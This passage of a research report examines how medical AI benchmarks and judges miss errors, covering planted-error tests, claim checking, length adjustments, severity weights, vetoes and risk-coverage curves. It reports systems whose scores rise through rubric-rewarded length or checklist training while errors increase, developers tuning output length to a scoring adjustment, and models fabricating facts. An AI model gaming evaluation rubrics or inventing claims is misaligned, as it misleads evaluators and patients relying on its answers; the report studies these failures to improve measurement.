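Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to catch more of the planted errors. The first was to turn their list of error types into 13 extra criteria, each with a penalty of 7 points. With the criterion that matched the planted error, the judge caught 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of treatment errors. It caught only 30.8% of wrong doses, 16.7% of wrong thresholds and 2.2% of omissions, even though the researchers had told it exactly what kind of error to look for.

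The result for invented evidence is less impressive than it looks. The researchers replaced the invented study in 30 answers with a real one published after 2024, and the judge labeled the real study fabricated in 29 of them. It made the same mistake with eight of ten older studies. The judge apparently reacted to specific citations it didn't recognize. A developer who used this criterion could penalize models for citing real research.

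The judge applied the criterion about failing to seek information to roughly 45% of the original answers, so that criterion didn't help distinguish them from the flawed ones.

Named criteria also work only for errors that someone has foreseen, and these 13 matched the planted errors exactly.

### Checking claims by search

The second repair works without a list of errors. GPT-4.1 split each answer into an average of about 32 claims, turned each claim into a Google search, and judged whether the results supported it. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, excluding errors that only remove text.

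The checker picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, since nobody had verified the originals.

According to a note in the appendix, the 55.3% covers only the original version of the claim that the error later changed. If so, the false-alarm problem could be severe, because the checker objected to more than half of these claims before anyone had altered them. How much it helped also depended on the type of error:

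| Planted error | Flawed claims caught | Original versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or schedule | 30 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Wrong threshold | 22 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

Wrong doses could be told apart from the originals, but wrong thresholds hardly could. A search for a blood pressure target may find several guidelines with different numbers, so the results could support a wrong target or fail to support a right one.

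More reliable sources might reduce the false alarms, but thorough checking is expensive. The researchers considered MedScore, a checker designed for medical answers, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, and they couldn't afford to verify them all. Claim checking also can't detect missing instructions, so it would have to be used alongside a coverage metric.

### Padding and length

Another way to test a grader is to damage more and more of an answer. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026) did this on HealthBench and WildBench, a general benchmark, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences. Scores fell sharply as more sentences were reversed, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect. Often, they had to make up more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%.

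The sharp drop in scores as more sentences are reversed may be consistent with the ties in the planted-error test. If the slope gives the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from zero to one, reversing one sentence in 25 would lower the score by only about 1.5 points out of 100 on average. That average could come from a large drop in a few answers and no change in the rest.

Judges may tolerate padding without preferring length itself. In Lin's experiment, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and the two models' average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). Lin concludes that judges reward the criteria an answer covers, and that longer answers to a question scored higher because they covered more of them.

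If that also holds for medical rubrics, where wrong additions often don't lower the score, it helps explain why checklist training can produce long answers with more errors. Adjusting scores for length would discourage padding, but it wouldn't distinguish a wrong dose from a right one.

### Are planted errors realistic?

Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors are less representative than the mistakes models make by themselves. One concern is that planted errors reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them. BUMP, an earlier test, used errors written by people because model-written ones turned out to be systematically different. In the HealthBench test, though, three planting models gave nearly the same paired AUROC (0.599 to 0.611), so the result doesn't depend on the tendencies of one model.

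Gharsallah and colleagues compared errors planted by experts with errors planted by models. Evaluators saw 100 pairs of answers without knowing which answer came from the expert, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. Both kinds of error were planted, so this doesn't show that either kind resembles the mistakes models make naturally.

Natural errors could be easier for a rubric to detect than planted ones. A model that gets a dose wrong may have learned little about the drug, so it may also miss other points and score lower. The planted-error test excludes this effect because it leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Natural errors could also be harder to detect if the judge has learned the same error as the model it grades. GPT-4.1 and o3, for example, both come from OpenAI and may have learned some of the same errors.

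The mix of errors is also artificial. Invented evidence made up 23% of the HealthBench pairs because it is easy to add to almost any answer, so its share doesn't reflect how often models invent evidence. The overall figure of 0.599 is therefore a poor estimate of how well HealthBench detects errors in ordinary use. The results for each error type are more informative, and the missing criteria for doses and thresholds would also be missing when these errors occur naturally.

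Researchers could address much of this objection by taking errors that clinicians have found in real answers, correcting them one at a time, and seeing whether the rubric score rises.

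## Which ways of scoring and reporting reveal the divergence?

The most reliable way to reveal a divergence is to report coverage and severe errors separately. Combining them into a single score requires an assumption about how many omissions are as bad as one dangerous statement, and a different assumption can reverse the ranking of two systems.

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 medical questions. Doctors have listed ten required facts for each question, two of them critical. One system, Broad, gives fuller answers, and the other, Careful, makes fewer severe errors. Every true claim the systems make is a required fact, and no answer contains more than one severe error.

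| | Broad | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts given, out of 1,000 | 850 | 665 |
| Critical facts given, out of 200 | 170 | 190 |
| False claims | 150 | 35 |
| Severe false claims | 10 | 2 |
| Average answer length in characters | 4,000 | 2,000 |

### Separate figures

When recall and severe errors are reported separately, Broad has 85% recall and a severe error in 10% of its answers, while Careful has 66.5% recall and a severe error in 2%. A doctor who checks every dose might prefer Broad, while a patient with nobody to ask might be better off with Careful. Nobody would need to weigh recall against severe errors if one system were better on both.

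The harm figure still needs a suitable unit, because rates per claim and per response can differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in conversations users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

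The 23% probably means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, since a model that was already right more than 81% of the time couldn't become 23% more likely to be right. If errors are independent, the two figures imply that GPT-5.5's responses contained up to about a quarter more claims each. A reader who saw only the 23% figure would expect far fewer faulty answers than users got.

### Choosing β

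Leaderboards rank systems by a single number, commonly F1. *F-beta*, which FORK used as a training reward, is a more general version of F1 in which a higher *β* gives more weight to recall.

In this example, leaving out a required fact counts *β*² times as much as making a false claim. An omission therefore counts four times as much when *β* = 2 and a quarter as much when *β* = 0.5.

| | Broad | Careful |
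|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.665 |
| F-beta, *β* = 2 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| F1 (*β* = 1) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| F-beta, *β* = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The ranking flips at a *β* of about 0.62. Whether *β* should be above or below that value depends on how bad omissions and false claims are for the person reading the answer, which the test results don't measure. Using F1 is still a choice, since it weights the two equally. F-beta also counts a wrong approval date and a wrong dose as equally bad, whatever the value of *β*.

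### Weighting errors and facts

Severity weights address that last problem. Suppose each required fact earns a point, each minor error loses one, and each severe error loses *w* points. Broad scores 850 − 140 − 10*w*, and Careful scores 665 − 33 − 2*w*. If *w* is 5, Broad scores higher, 660 to 622. If *w* is 24, the weight in NOHARM's July version, Careful scores higher, 584 to 470.

The two systems tie when *w* is 9.75. Publishing that break-even weight would be more useful than publishing either total, because readers could then judge whether a severe error is more than about ten times as bad as a minor one. Many people could judge that even if they couldn't defend an exact weight.

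Evaluators can also weight the required facts, as Jafari and colleagues do with their 1-to-5 ratings of relevance and salience. Their formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

importance = *α* × (relevance − 1)/4 + *β* × (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all the required facts

Here *α* and *β* set the balance between relevance and salience, and this *β* is unrelated to the one in F-beta. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a fact rated 5 on both scales has an importance of 1, a fact rated 2 on both has 0.25, and a fact rated 1 on both has 0.

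Suppose the critical facts in the example are rated 5 and the others 2. Careful's recall rises from 66.5% to 77%, while Broad's stays at 85% because it covers the same share of both kinds. Careful would score higher only if a critical fact counted more than 10.25 times as much as an ordinary one. With these ratings it counts only four times as much, so the scale limits how much a critical omission can lower the score. Weighted recall also ignores false claims, so Broad could make twice as many and still score 85%.

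Fixing the weights before the test at least stops a developer from choosing weights that favour its own system. Med Evidence Bench, a medical benchmark from a Chinese team, set its weights and safety rules on 1 May 2026, before testing any models.

### A veto for dangerous errors

Med Evidence Bench also uses a *veto*, which gives an answer no points if it contains any disqualifying error. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe 1,536 questions, including 365 based on real laboratory reports. Physicians listed what each answer should contain and, for the open-ended questions, safety-critical errors such as misusing a threshold or altering a test result. The main score is:

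score = Σ 1[*E*ᵢ = 0] × *P*ᵢ ÷ Σ *D*ᵢ

*P*ᵢ is the number of points answer *i* earned for expected content, *D*ᵢ is the most it could have earned, and *E*ᵢ is its penalty for safety-critical errors. The term 1[*E*ᵢ = 0] equals 1 if the answer has no such errors and 0 otherwise.

If one answer earns 8 of 10 points without a safety error and another earns 9 of 10 with one, the score is (8 + 0)/20 = 40%. An answer with a safety error loses all its points regardless of the size of the penalty, so a small error is scored the same as a deadly one.

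Vetoing answers that contain a severe error doesn't change the ranking of Broad and Careful. Broad loses the points from 10 answers and falls from 85% to 76.5%, and Careful falls from 66.5% to about 65.2%. Broad would stay ahead until about 23 of its 100 answers contained a severe error. A vetoed answer also scores the same as a blank one, although for some questions a blank answer is much safer than a wrong dose.

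The benchmark also publishes a separate safety score, which is one minus the share of available penalty points that a model incurred. On the laboratory questions, the ten models averaged 0.955 for safety, but their main scores ranged from only 0.182 to 0.447. With 715 safety criteria of roughly equal weight, a safety score of 0.955 means about 32 errors, enough to void at most 9% of the 365 answers. Most of the lost points must therefore have come from missing content, which the main score alone couldn't have shown.

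A veto also makes grading mistakes more serious, because one false alarm erases an answer's entire score. When the researchers checked their automatic grader against physicians, it did worse than the average physician in only one of six categories, safety-critical errors (0.906 against 0.930 on an F1-type measure of agreement). Like HealthBench's rubrics, the veto misses dangerous statements that nobody listed.

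### Adjusting for length

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length with this formula:

adjusted score = score − rate × (characters − 2,000)/500

The rate is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for its harder subset and 0.20 for the Consensus criteria. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points. OpenAI estimated the rates by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity, so each rate measures how much the score tended to rise as answers got longer.

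The adjustment can reverse rankings. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 on HealthBench by 64.2 to 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904. After adjustment, GPT-5 led by 57.7 to 50.9. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, announces in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) that its medical model had the highest unadjusted score in its comparison on the harder subset. An appendix gives the adjusted scores for the model's non-thinking mode:

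| | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Approximate average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 4,100 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 1,700 characters |

The choice of adjustment rate matters as much as the choice of severity weight. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical training raised the HealthBench score of Apertus-70B, an open model, by 10.0 points, or by 4.6 points after adjustment. The adjustment used the 1.47-point rate that OpenAI applies to HealthBench Professional. At OpenAI's rate for HealthBench itself, the trained model would score about 31.0 and the original 31.9, so the gain would disappear.

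This adjustment penalizes length regardless of content. At the HealthBench Professional rate, Broad's 4,000-character answers lose 5.9 points, and correcting all 150 false claims would leave that penalty essentially unchanged. Changing "50 mg" to the right dose of "5 mg" shortens an answer by one character, which reduces the penalty by 0.003 points. Deleting 500 characters of errors reduces it by exactly as much as deleting 500 characters of good advice.

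Length is also a poor proxy for error on these rubrics. In their study of checklist training, Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers met more presence criteria, but length had essentially no relationship with the share of absence criteria met.

Developers already tune their systems to the length adjustment. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a medical system built by their company, TietAI. They worked out which answer lengths scored best on HealthBench Professional, then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters by cutting words but keeping clinical content. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

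If those scores include the adjustment, as their explanation implies, the smaller penalty alone should have raised the shorter answers' score by 4.7 points. The score rose by only about one point, so the answers must have lost about 3.6 points on the rubric itself. In the paper's results table, the score from a second model judge falls from 67.7 to 65.9, although a footnote calls the change an increase. Clinicians may still prefer the shorter answers, but the higher score doesn't mean that those answers contain more of what clinicians asked for or fewer mistakes.

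### Comparing at equal coverage

A system that skips difficult questions will usually have a lower error rate than one that answers everything. To compare them fairly, researchers can make both answer the same share of questions. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the theory of this trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors in 2010. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions of coverage and selective risk. Coverage here means only the share of questions a system attempts. When every error counts equally, *selective risk* is the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

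The system gives each answer an uncertainty score and withholds any answer that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold increases coverage, the share of questions answered, and plotting the error rate against coverage produces a *risk-coverage curve*. A system whose curve is lower everywhere makes fewer errors at every level of coverage. If the curves cross, which system is better depends on how many questions it has to answer.

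Evaluators can compare systems at a fixed coverage (the share of questions answered) or at a fixed error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two ways of estimating how confident a small model, Qwen-7B, is in its answers to science questions. The better method cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 37% to 27%, and raised the coverage possible at a 10% error rate from 1% to 46%. The error rate at a given coverage therefore depends on how well a system recognizes its own mistakes as well as on what it knows.

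Reporting coverage at a fixed error rate can hide large differences if few systems reach that rate. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 15 languages on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model did not reach a 5% error rate in any language at any confidence threshold, so its coverage at that rate was zero in all 15. At 50% coverage, however, its error rate was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu.

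Comparing two points from different curves can also be misleading. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents in research groups, reports that the software cut the error rate among attempted answers from 51.8% to 10.4% in one test, while coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. Out of every 100 questions, right answers rose from about 41 to 56 and wrong ones fell from about 44 to 7, although the percentages alone look like a trade of coverage for accuracy.

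Researchers who train a model to abstain can check whether it now declines questions it used to get right. Altinisik and colleagues define recall as the number of questions the new model answers correctly, divided by that number plus the number it used to get right but now declines. For Qwen2.5-3B, self-consistency had the highest selective accuracy, with 90% of its answers right, compared with 79% for VeriFY. But its F1 score, which combines selective accuracy with recall, was 41, compared with 82 for VeriFY. Recall penalizes abstention a little too much, because it counts the original model's lucky guesses as knowledge.

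### Comparing at equal length

For long answers, the equivalent is to compare systems at the same number of claims. Suppose someone removes Broad's 300 least confident claims, leaving 700, the same number as Careful makes. If 110 of the removed claims were false, 660 true and 40 false claims remain, almost the same as Careful's 665 and 35. Careful's higher precision would then come mainly from making fewer claims.

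Careful might still have fewer severe errors, though. If Broad had high confidence in 7 of its 10 severe errors, those 7 would remain after the cut, compared with Careful's 2. Severe errors therefore need a separate curve.

Removing uncertain text also removes correct text. In *SpanUQ* (2026), dropping the 20% of passages that a detector rated most uncertain reduced the human-judged error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%, so about half of the dropped passages must have been correct. A system can lose less information by making a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it, for example by giving a decade instead of a year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) plots risk-coverage curves for this method.

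The same study also put a confidence threshold in the prompt for two open models. With other methods, thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 gave nearly the same results, and errors did not consistently fall. Stating a threshold, as the penalty scheme for short questions does, may therefore not be enough to produce a usable curve.

When no confidence scores are available, the number of claims per required fact is an easy substitute. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for each required fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2, though Jafari and colleagues found that their recall was nearly equal. A tester can also ask both systems for 300 words and count the errors.

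### Counting only useful and safe answers

A *joint success measure* counts an output only if it is useful and safe. SusVibes, for example, counts code only if it works and resists attack. Suppose a medical answer succeeds if it contains the two critical facts and has no severe error. Broad includes both facts in 70 answers, 6 of which have a severe error, so 64 succeed. Careful includes both in 90 answers, 2 of which have a severe error, so 88 succeed. Careful scores higher on this measure, but Broad would probably score higher if "useful" meant covering at least eight of the ten facts.

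The strictest version requires a perfect answer. In a virology test that OpenAI uses, each of 350 questions lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing rarely succeeds, but a model that misses one true statement gets the same score as a model that selects only false ones.

Researchers who report a joint score still need to publish the usefulness and safety results separately. A joint score of 64% could mean that, out of 100 answers, 64 were useful and none were dangerous, or that all 100 were useful and 36 were dangerous. The joint score can also rise while danger increases, as it did when Claude Fable 5.1 produced a larger number of secure features than Fable 5.0 but also a larger number of flawed ones.

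### Users and deployed systems

Trials with users show whether errors and omissions in a system's output remain in the finished work. In the NOHARM trial, physicians left out some of the AI's good suggestions, so a score for the AI alone would have overstated how much patients might benefit. Such trials are usually too small to measure rare errors well. For example, the trial with law students had only 18 hallucinations in total.

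Records of deployed systems cover far more cases than hand-written tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. An automatic system then labelled the replies. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied, a rate too low to measure with a few hundred hand-written prompts.

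Estimates from deployment records can also be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own are sometimes significantly biased. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor under the same method, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. The users in these conversations were also responding to GPT-5.4 and might have replied differently to GPT-5.5. Deployment records also miss some severe errors, because a patient who follows bad advice may never report it.

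### How many cases?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many independent cases from each model:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Suppose a severe error occurs in 0.056% of replies, the same rate as OpenAI's harassment estimate, and a new model halves it to 0.028%. The sum in brackets is about 0.00084, and the squared difference is 0.0000000784. Dividing the sum by the squared difference and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 84,000 replies from each model. Automatic labelling can handle that many, but physicians can't realistically read them all.

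Broad and Careful are easier to tell apart because their severe errors are more common. If the two systems were equally dangerous, their severe errors would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2 about 3% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, which is the same ratio, would occur about 21% of the time. Reports should give the number of severe errors along with the percentage.

The table matches each design to the divergence it can detect.

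| Design | Divergence it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coverage and harm figures | Coverage rises while the reported kind of error doesn't fall | Changes in severity, if all errors count equally |
| Penalty for wrong answers | More right answers gained by guessing | Differences in severity |
| F-beta with a low *β* | More required facts, but many more false claims | Differences in severity |
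| Severity weights | Fewer errors in total, but more severe ones | Changes too small to matter at the chosen weights |
| Importance weights | More facts in total, but fewer critical ones | False claims |
| Veto | Listed dangerous errors in more answers | Unlisted errors, and gains in coverage that outweigh the vetoes |
| Length adjustment | Higher scores that come from longer answers | Errors in answers of the same length |
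| Equal coverage or length | More errors from answering or saying more | How the system behaves at its normal setting |
| Joint success measure | More useful outputs, but few more that are also safe | A rise in dangerous outputs alongside safe ones |
| Planted errors | A score that stays the same when an answer becomes more dangerous | How often such errors occur naturally |
| Trials with users | Better AI output without safer finished work | Rare errors |
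| Records of deployed systems | More rare errors in ordinary use as coverage improves | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
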